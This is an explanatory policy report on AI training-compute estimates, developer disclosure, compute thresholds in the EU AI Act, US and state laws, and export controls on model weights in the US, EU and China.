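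Epoch AI labels each record by its likely error, and the labels matter a good deal near a legal threshold. Suppose the database gives a model's compute as exactly 10^25 FLOP:

| Label | Stated accuracy | Range for an entry of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 30 | 3.3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 |

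Even for a "confident" entry, the whole range lies above the EU threshold only if the estimate is more than three times the threshold. Estimates for the largest models are well above that level. For models nearer the threshold, an estimate can give a regulator a reason to ask questions, but it can't replace the developer's own figure.

### What company accounts reveal

Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors how they spend money, and some report their spending on computing for research and development (R&D). MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, did so in their prospectuses before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these totals with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. It also includes an earlier Epoch AI estimate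 for OpenAI, which did not come from a prospectus.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Estimated share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Most of the money went on other work, such as small-scale experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. IBM reported broadly similar spending. It told the transparency index that one Granite model cost $10 million, of which $2 million went on the final pre-training run. The company Writer is an exception, since Wan and colleagues interpret its statement to mean that about 80% of the cost went on the final run.

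The percentages are rough. Denain and Wu converted Epoch AI's compute estimates to dollars, assuming that a chip-hour cost $1.50 to $3.00 and that pre-training utilisation was 15% to 35%. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%. Z.ai's total covers only computing bought from other companies, so its true R&D spending may be higher and the share for final runs lower.

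Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Denain and Wu's categories also differ from the legal ones. They treat synthetic data as part of the research that precedes a final run, whereas the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data toward the model's total.

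Estimating one model's compute from a company's accounts is harder still. With Denain and Wu's ranges for price and utilisation, $1 million buys between 1.8 × 10^23 and 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP on the type of chip they assume. MiniMax's entire R&D spending would then buy between 2.5 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If 22.6% of the money went to final runs, those runs used between 6 × 10^24 and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total, divided among several models. One of those models might have exceeded the EU threshold, or none. The accounts can rule out some very large training runs, but they don't show how much compute a particular model used.

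In March 2026 Denain and Wu expected more evidence of this kind if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX went public. Such filings would show the scale of spending at larger companies, but not the amount spent on each model unless a company reported it separately.

### Why companies withhold the figure

Companies that withhold information mostly cite competition as the reason. Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators: the information was proprietary, and withholding it protected competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the answer for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30.

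Google gave the most specific argument against publishing training compute. It endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method for measuring compute but does not publish the result. It is concerned that competitors could combine the number of FLOP with the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the training data to work out how it builds its models. It also says attackers could use the same facts for reverse engineering.

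Anyone who knows two of a model's training compute, parameter count and training token count can calculate the third with the parameter method. For example, AI21's 2024 figures of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and 1.2 trillion tokens imply a model of about 83 billion parameters, if the model was dense and both figures describe the same training. A developer that wants to keep its parameter count secret therefore has reason not to publish both compute and token count.

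But this is an argument against publishing the figures together. A compute total on its own, rounded to one significant figure, fits many combinations of model size and data. Google's security argument is weaker, because Google does not explain what attack a rounded total would make possible. Rivals can also make their own estimates, perhaps better than the public's, although they would still learn something from a precise official figure.

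IBM and Writer show that a company can publish its training compute and stay in business, but their example may not apply to OpenAI or Google. IBM and Writer sell mainly to other businesses, which often want detailed information before they build on a model, and neither is competing to train the largest model.

If developers published their models' training compute, researchers could test their estimates against the figures and correct the trends based on those estimates. Journalists and legislators could see which models exceed a threshold without taking the company's word for it or inferring it from a regulator's silence. Customers and local communities could put a developer's energy claims in context. A rounded total would be enough for most of these purposes.

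A company could also give the figure in confidence to a regulator or an independent auditor. The regulator could then apply a compute threshold and question the calculation. This would address most of the commercial objection, because competitors would learn nothing as long as the recipient kept the figure secure. Outside researchers would still have nothing to test their estimates against, though an auditor could help a little by publicly confirming only whether a model was above or below a threshold.

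Developers that publish nothing about their training compute may already be reporting it confidentially in the EU. Wan and colleagues note that the AI Act requires little public disclosure from model developers, and that its voluntary code of practice only encourages them to consider publishing what they document. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, and all three scored zero on the nine compute indicators.

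## Laws that require developers to report training compute

The EU requires developers of the largest models to report their training compute to regulators. California uses compute mainly to decide which companies have other duties. The US federal government dropped its reporting requirement after less than 15 months.

### The revoked US order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from companies for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The reports had to cover how the company protected its training work and weights from theft, who held the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests,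 but the order did not list total training compute. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on large training runs and clusters, including planned ones, and then answer the agency's questions. BIS never issued a final rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

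The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun requiring reports. Little is known about what the government collected, and no compute figures from the reports are publicly known.

The order may have applied to very few models. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in the database behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is xAI's Grok-3, released a month after the order was revoked. Epoch AI assumes that the largest training runs at that time lasted about 100 days, so xAI probably began training Grok-3 while the order was in force and would have had to report it.

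No general federal requirement to report training compute appears to have replaced the order. Ansari's September 2026 comparison of threshold rules lists the order as revoked and includes no federal successor, but it also leaves out state laws.

### When a developer must notify the EU

The EU uses two compute thresholds. Under its guidelines, the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only indicative. For example, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

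The second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties. (The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.)

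A final training run costs about $140,000 at the 10^23 FLOP threshold, $14 million at 10^25 and $140 million at 10^26, assuming $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation.

The Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's development. Suppose a company plans a model at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it without notifying the Commission. A year later, it decides to add 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of further training. The new total will be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two weeks start when the company knows it will cross the threshold, which may be before the extra training begins.

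The EU can ask for notice this early because developers have to reserve chips long before a large run. *Recital 112* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, gives this reason. It adds that early notice matters most for open-source models, because the measures the Act requires may be harder to take once the weights are public.

The notification must contain the compute estimate and a description of how the provider made it, including any approximations. The Commission therefore receives an estimate that most large developers do not publish, with enough explanation to question it.

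### How a provider can contest the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. The usual argument would be that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Because the model may not exist yet, the provider can submit forecast benchmark scores as well as actual ones. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the architecture, parameter count, training data and expected use of tools.

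A provider that contests the classification bears the burden of proof and must still meet its duties in the meantime. It cannot rely on its safety measures, since in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses a risk that someone has to manage. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

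These disputes will probably become more common, because the compute threshold is fixed while the group of "the most advanced models" changes. The Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model took just over 10^25 FLOP to train has a much better case that it isn't among the most advanced now that the largest known training run used about 50 times as much compute.

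If a provider fails to report a model above the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk, and it can fine the provider. It can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges that the model matches the most advanced ones in capability or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, a model's autonomy and its ability to use tools can be decisive in this judgment.

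### What the Commission sees and what it publishes

Providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP don't have to notify the European Commission, but most must keep technical documentation. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources and energy use among the documentation's contents. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request the documentation, and national authorities can request it through the Office. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate document, and the Commission does not list compute among its contents. The public receives a summary of the training content.

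Open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold may be exempt from keeping the technical documentation. The provider of an open-source model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have no official record of the model's compute for the AI Office to request. To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the weights and architecture, which give the parameter count, but the parameter method also requires the number of training tokens.

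Paragraph 6 of the Act's *Article 52* also requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or a count of the models that providers have reported to it.

The European Commission clearly holds some of this information. It reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that the AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025, when the duties began. It also says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice, so it must have at least a rough idea of which providers are relevant.

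The Commission's information may still be far from complete. The duties applied to providers for a year before the Commission could enforce them. More than seven months into that year, Bertuzzi (2026) quoted an AI Office official as saying that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones had hesitated to share information. The official's complaint included the mandatory summary of training data but did not specifically mention compute notifications. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal information requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

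Even if a list were published, a large model could lawfully be missing from it. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission also treats all versions that a provider develops from the same pre-training run as one model. For example, a company that began selling a model in May 2025 might release a much stronger version under a new name in December 2026. If both came from the same pre-training run, the new release would still have until August 2027. The Commission acknowledges that determining whether a release is a new model may require technical details that are not public. A model could also be missing because the provider had successfully contested its classification, or because the Commission was protecting a trade secret.

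Without the list, business customers can't look up which models the extra duties apply to, and researchers can't check their own counts against an official one.

### California and other laws with a compute threshold

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, notes that legislators had raised this amount from $100 million after opposition.

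A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must include the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a general framework for managing such risks. None of these lists includes training compute, and the committee's analysis mentions no duty to tell the state that a model has crossed the threshold.

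Each company therefore decides for itself whether the law applies to it. A transparency report is only weak evidence that a model exceeded 10^26 operations, because developers also publish similar documents for smaller models. If there is no report, the model may be below the threshold, or the company may have miscounted or ignored the law. To find out which, the state would have to obtain the compute figure another way.

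California requires large developers to give its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using frontier models inside the company. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same general approach. A company that trains a model with compute above a set threshold becomes a frontier developer and has other duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. New York's threshold is also 10^26 operations. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties for very large models, and a decree under the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies responsible for these models must assess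 and reduce risks over the model's life and submit the results to the science ministry.

The table compares the rules whose treatment of the compute figure is clearest.

| Rule | Threshold | Must the developer report a compute figure? | Who can see the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | For large clusters; not listed for models | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative) | On request, with an exemption for some open-source models | AI Office, and national authorities through it |
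| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 | Yes, with the method of estimation | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | No | The developer |

### How many models the thresholds cover

A threshold that covers a handful of models when legislators choose it can soon cover hundreds. To project how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI first estimated the largest training run in each future year from hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum roughly as it has been since 2010. Finally, it applied that distribution to the number of notable models it expected developers to release.

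| Epoch AI scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: spending on the largest runs levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: spending booms and more companies compete | about 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about tenfold every 18 months. Epoch AI expects training compute of 10^26 FLOP to go from the very top of the range in 2025 to about average for a notable model in 2030.

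*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also covers the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It gives a 90% confidence interval of 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's median projection is 80 models above 10^26 at the start of 2028 and 235 at the start of 2030. Interpolating between these gives about 137 for the end of 2028, near the top of GovAI's range. The forecasts are reasonably close, although both would be too high if growth in training compute slowed sharply.

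Actual counts are harder to find than forecasts. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. To reach GovAI's range by the end of 2028, developers would have to add about 20 to 80 models a year on average. The EU's notifications would be a good test of this forecast if the Commission published the total number. California's law doesn't produce a similar count, because developers don't have to register their models.

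The definition of a model also affects the totals. Epoch AI counts each new pre-training run once, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, as one model. The Commission defines a model in much the same way, so Epoch AI's numbers are a fairly good guide to the Commission's future workload. California requires a new transparency report for each substantially modified version, so there could be many more reports than models there.

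Epoch AI's projections probably miss more models as a threshold falls further behind the largest training runs. They cover only models that are public and notable, for instance because many people use or cite them. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, the EU's lower threshold. Only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. By 2030 many models above 10^26 FLOP may also not be notable, so the median projection of 235 models above that threshold could be too low even if its assumptions about spending are right.

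A relative threshold, which rises with the largest training run, is one way to limit the number of models covered. GovAI estimates that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number. But a relative threshold would exempt next year's models from duties that apply to equally capable models today. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which the developer may not have disclosed.

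### What the thresholds leave out

**Models that never reach the market.** The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But the European Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that runs part of a company's customer service would probably be covered, while one that only helps researchers design experiments might not be. Ansari notes that it is still unclear how duties for internal use would work in practice.

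California's definition has no such limit, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes the model available to someone else. Before then, the state may receive only the confidential risk summaries, and only from companies above the revenue threshold.

The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP lets the EU cover a dangerous one if someone notices it. Providers of these models don't have to notify the Commission, so the first warning would probably have to come from the scientific panel, an outside researcher or the AI Office's own inquiries. SB 53 includes no similar power. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced this with annual recommendations from the Department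 of Technology, starting by January 2027. The legislature would have to change the law to act on them.

None of the threshold rules in Ansari's comparison covers inference, the computation used to run a model, so a provider can give a released model ten times as much computation for each answer without having to send the Commission a new figure.

### Compute as a first filter

The European Commission gives practical reasons for using training compute to identify general-purpose models. Officials can't write a complete list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose, and a rule based on model size would need a second threshold for the amount of data. Compute combines size and data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily, even before training. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and says it may adopt other criteria later.

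Critics doubt that training compute is a good enough proxy for risk. Ansari cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between the two is too unstable to support a threshold. She also argues that thresholds don't account for what developers can do with a model after training. Other researchers in Ansari's survey would keep the thresholds but add capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari similarly calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

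The objection is strongest against laws that rely only on compute to identify dangerous models. A compute threshold can misclassify some models and still be a useful filter if the law provides a way to correct the errors. In the EU, a provider can contest the classification of a harmless model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. California limits the burden by putting most duties on companies with high revenue, but it would need new legislation to cover a model below the threshold.

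The 10^25 FLOP threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission can change it without a new law. By GovAI's figures, raising it to 10^26 would roughly halve the number of covered models by the end of 2028. The AI Office would then have more time for the largest models, but would no longer automatically receive compute figures for models between the two thresholds.

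## How export-control law classifies AI models

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security created an export-control code for the weights of the most advanced AI models. It announced four months later that it would not enforce the code, and repealed it on 19 November 2026 without replacing it with another control on weights. A company that sends weights abroad today often has nothing to file, although exports to some countries, to some recipients or for some uses still require a licence.

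### How an export classification works

An Export Control Classification Number, or *ECCN*, is a five-character code on BIS's Commerce Control List. In 4E091, the former code for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. In place of the E, D would mean software and A would mean equipment.

An exporter first checks whether the item falls under the export rules, since published software and technology generally do not. It then looks for an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that describes the item. Each ECCN lists reasons for control, and the exporter checks whether those reasons require a licence for the destination. It must also check the recipient and the use, because even an ordinary item can need a licence if the exporter knows it will go to something such as a weapons programme. If the transaction needs a licence, the exporter may qualify for a *licence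 exception*, which is a standing permission with conditions. Otherwise it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence.

An item that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but matches no Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) is called *EAR99*. Companies can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence. They normally classify their own products, though they can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to do it. BIS warns that its classification does not determine whether an item is subject to the regulations. It also does not have to grant a licence, even if it has advised that approval is likely.

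BIS reviews applications with other departments, including Defense and Energy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's decisions would better reflect security risks if it also consulted these departments before changing or removing a licence's conditions.

How much the government learns about an export depends on whether it needs a licence and whether an exception applies. A licence application describes the item, the recipient and the intended use. A licence exception may require the exporter to notify BIS, or only to keep records. If a company emails an EAR99 file to a customer in a country for which it needs no licence, it sends nothing to BIS and makes no customs declaration, so the company's own records may be the only evidence of the transfer.

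### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the code ECCN 4E091 and also controlled chips. The code covered the unpublished parameters of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations. That count included fine-tuning but not collecting and preparing training data.

Exporting these weights to any country required a licence. BIS planned to approve most applications for 18 places, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan, and to refuse most others. Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 could use a licence exception to store weights at sufficiently secure sites almost anywhere except China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

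AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in a public collection of AI policy documents, includes a security condition on connections to the weights. If a connection was fast enough to leak the whole model within six months, the company had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed interface. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit format, so the limit for a model of that size would be about 51 kilobytes per second. A popular chatbot sends out text faster than that, so this condition would have applied to most large commercial services.

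The code also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips made with US technology. If a cloud company helped a customer from outside the United States and the 18 places train a model this large, it was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

BIS gave two main reasons for controlling weights so strictly. Weights are easy to copy, so a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do. Someone who has the weights can also remove a developer's safeguards more easily than someone who only uses the model through a website.

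### Why the line moved with open models

BIS excluded published weights from the code. It thought the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, and cited small research groups studying AI safety and small companies building translation tools as examples. It also judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

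A second exclusion covered closed models that were behind the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model if they could download a better one for free. The test used training compute. Let N be the number of operations needed to train a model that scores as well as the best open model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. A closed model needed a licence only if:

training operations ≥ 10^26 and training operations ≥ N

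N also affected people who fine-tuned open models and kept the result private. The open-model exclusion still covered them if they added no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of N, whichever was higher. The values of N in this table are invented.

| N | Compute line for closed models | Does a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations need a licence? | Extra training allowed on an open model |
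|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Yes | 2 × 10^25 |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | 3.75 × 10^25 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | No | 7.5 × 10^25 |

In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the second exclusion probably made no difference at first. As open models improved, N would have risen and more closed models would no longer have needed a licence. Licence applications could then have fallen even if companies exported just as many models.

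N also depends on how efficiently developers can train. If a new technique halved the compute needed to match the same open model, N would halve too, and some closed models might need a licence again. The test also did not directly compare a closed model's abilities with those of the best open model, so an inefficiently trained closed model could perform worse and still need a licence, while a very efficiently trained one could perform better and not need one.

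Companies could apply the test themselves, using BIS's guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. A developer could therefore decide that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations was exempt, without telling BIS that the model existed.

### The rule that BIS did not enforce

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the government was withdrawing it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS also reminded exporters of its *catch-all* controls, which depend on what an exporter knows about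 how an item will be used rather than on its classification code. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) notes that BIS applied this warning to chips used to train AI models.

A press release cannot repeal a regulation, though, and BIS issued the formal repeal a year and a half later. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rules take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject them through a special procedure.

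The Commerce Department argued that it had only begun to repeal the rule and told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final, so Congress had nothing to review. But GAO found that the order not to enforce the rule was final, applied to every exporter and removed duties the rule had created. It concluded that the order was itself a rule and that the department should have sent it to Congress.

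GAO distinguished this from cases in which an agency only sets priorities or delays penalties. In 2023, for example, the Education Department temporarily stopped telling credit bureaus when borrowers missed student loan payments, but the borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing. GAO found a closer parallel in its January 2026 decision about credit unions. Their regulator had announced in a press statement that some of them no longer had to report their overdraft fee income, and GAO had treated ending that requirement as a rule too.

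Warren had the decision printed in the Senate's record, which congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) reproduces. The decision did not restart enforcement. However, the law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the export-control law, so a company that relied on the press release still faced some legal risk. In August 2026, eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still contained the licence exception for model weights.

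The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS also confirmed there that the government had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists ECCN 4E091, the control on foreign-made weights and the related licence exception among the provisions that BIS removed. The new rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, but it already has legal force.

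From 15 May 2025 until the repeal, a company that sent covered weights abroad without a required licence broke a rule that nobody enforced, and the missing application was a reporting gap. Since the repeal, the same transfer is usually a classification gap. The government probably knew about as little about these transfers before the repeal as it does now.

A few specialised models may still match another code. For example, software for breaking encryption has its own entry on the control list, and a model built for that purpose might fall under it. A general-purpose model that can also write such software is much harder to classify.

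### Four ways a model can reach a foreign user

| Route | Is it an export under US law? | What record does it leave? |
|---|---|---|
| A company sends the weights privately | Yes | The company's own files, plus a licence application if the country, recipient or use requires one |
| A company publishes the weights for download | No, if they meet the legal test for publication | The hosting site's download count |
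| A foreign customer pays to use the model over the internet | Generally no | The provider's accounts and usage logs |
| A foreign customer rents computing power abroad to train or run a model | The rental generally is not, but supplying the chips may need a licence | Customer checks, and licence applications for larger amounts |

**Private transfer** is the only route on which the model itself is clearly an export. It includes a developer sending weights to its own data centre in another country, so one product launch can involve several exports even if no customer receives them.

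A file legally counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. A website that gives weights only to approved researchers might not meet this test. Download counts are a poor substitute for an export record because one person may download a file many times, or share a single download with many people.

A customer who pays for access to a model receives its answers but not its weights. In 2025, BIS chose not to put new restrictions on access through apps or *application programming interfaces* (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model. It wanted people abroad to benefit from the best models while the weights stayed in secure places. A provider may know which countries its customers are in, but it has no general duty to report this to BIS.

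**Rented computing power.** BIS previously took the view that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a significant exception to that advice. The rule requires a licence for chips once a data centre provides more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* to companies based in China or the other countries the rule covers. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations.

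*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) estimates that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, 750 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. They would need more than a year to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A Chinese company could therefore train a modest model in a data centre within the limit, but not one of the largest. The limit also applies to the combined capacity of data centres that operate as a single pool. But a customer that rents smaller amounts from several unconnected providers might stay below the limit at each one, and no single provider would see the total.

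The rule also affects paid access to models. According to Holland & Knight, the limit can cover computing power sold to a customer outside China if that customer uses it to provide AI models to a Chinese company. Data centres therefore need some information about their customers' customers. If a data centre will not supply enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review.

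In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, wherever the chips were going. Many companies took this to cover purchases but not rentals, and Southeast Asian countries became large importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. BIS now says the 2023 wording always covered chips when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of their computing power, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. If BIS is right, some apparent classification gaps were actually reporting gaps, because the rentals required a licence. Self-reports might reveal a few of these rentals, though a company that disagrees with BIS's interpretation has little reason to file one.

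### Bills on remote access

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would give BIS explicit power to control foreign users' remote access to technology under its jurisdiction. It had not become law by November, and unless Congress finishes passing it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

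The bill still matters because BIS's authority is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it assumed it needed a change in the law to regulate remote access. A company challenging the November rule could argue that BIS has claimed a power it had asked Congress to grant. BIS would probably answer that the rule controls where chips go and what they are for, which existing law allows. A new law would settle much of this argument, but it would produce a count of remote users only if BIS also required providers to report them.

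### How the EU and China classify AI models

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Sending software or technology electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export, as does making it available online to people there. National authorities license exports, mostly on the basis of a common EU list. The 2025 update to that list added quantum computers and some advanced chips, but no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models. An unlisted item can still need a licence, for instance if the exporter knows it is meant for chemical or nuclear weapons.

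A developer in Paris that sends unpublished weights to a customer in Brazil may be exporting them, as may one in California, but neither usually has to file a form. If the Paris developer publishes the weights instead, the EU list's exemption for software and technology in the public domain will generally apply.

China has a separate list of technologies whose export the government prohibits or restricts. In 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations and some speech and language technology to the list. Exporters of restricted technology need a licence. For technology that is free to export, companies must still register the contract with the commerce authorities.

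In principle, China keeps a register even of technology transfers that it does not restrict, which neither the US nor the EU does for most software. But a public download involves no contract with a foreign buyer, so the register probably misses the open-weight models through which a lot of Chinese AI technology reaches other countries.

Chinese officials also review sales of companies. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Manus's founders had started it in China and moved it to Singapore. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with the country's rules on export controls, technology exports and foreign investment. Manus had built its product largely on other companies' models, so the technology in question was probably software and expertise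 rather than the weights of a very large model. An export record organised around weights files would miss a transfer like this, in which the engineers and the company move.

### Should model weights have a category?

Export controls on model weights are hard to enforce because a weights file can cross a border over an encrypted connection that looks like any other, whereas customs officers can inspect a crate of servers. BIS partly acknowledged this difficulty in 2025, when it chose not to control models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because they were already available around the world. The same argument applies to larger models as foreign developers pass that level and publish their weights.

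Licensing could also harm research. Small groups that study a model's weaknesses often need its weights, and a collaboration between universities in two countries could stall while waiting for a license. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided most of this harm by exempting published models, but researchers using unpublished models would still have needed a license or an exception.

Export controls on model weights also raise a constitutional question in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. US courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Weights are a harder case because a computer produces them and people cannot read them in the ordinary sense. The free-speech objection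 is strongest against requiring a licence to publish weights, and weaker against requiring one to sell a secret file to a single customer.

BIS has no export-control category for the largest closed models, so it does not know how many copies are stored abroad, in which countries, or under what security. If someone stole a copy from a foreign data centre, officials might first have to ask the developer whether it had ever sent the model there.

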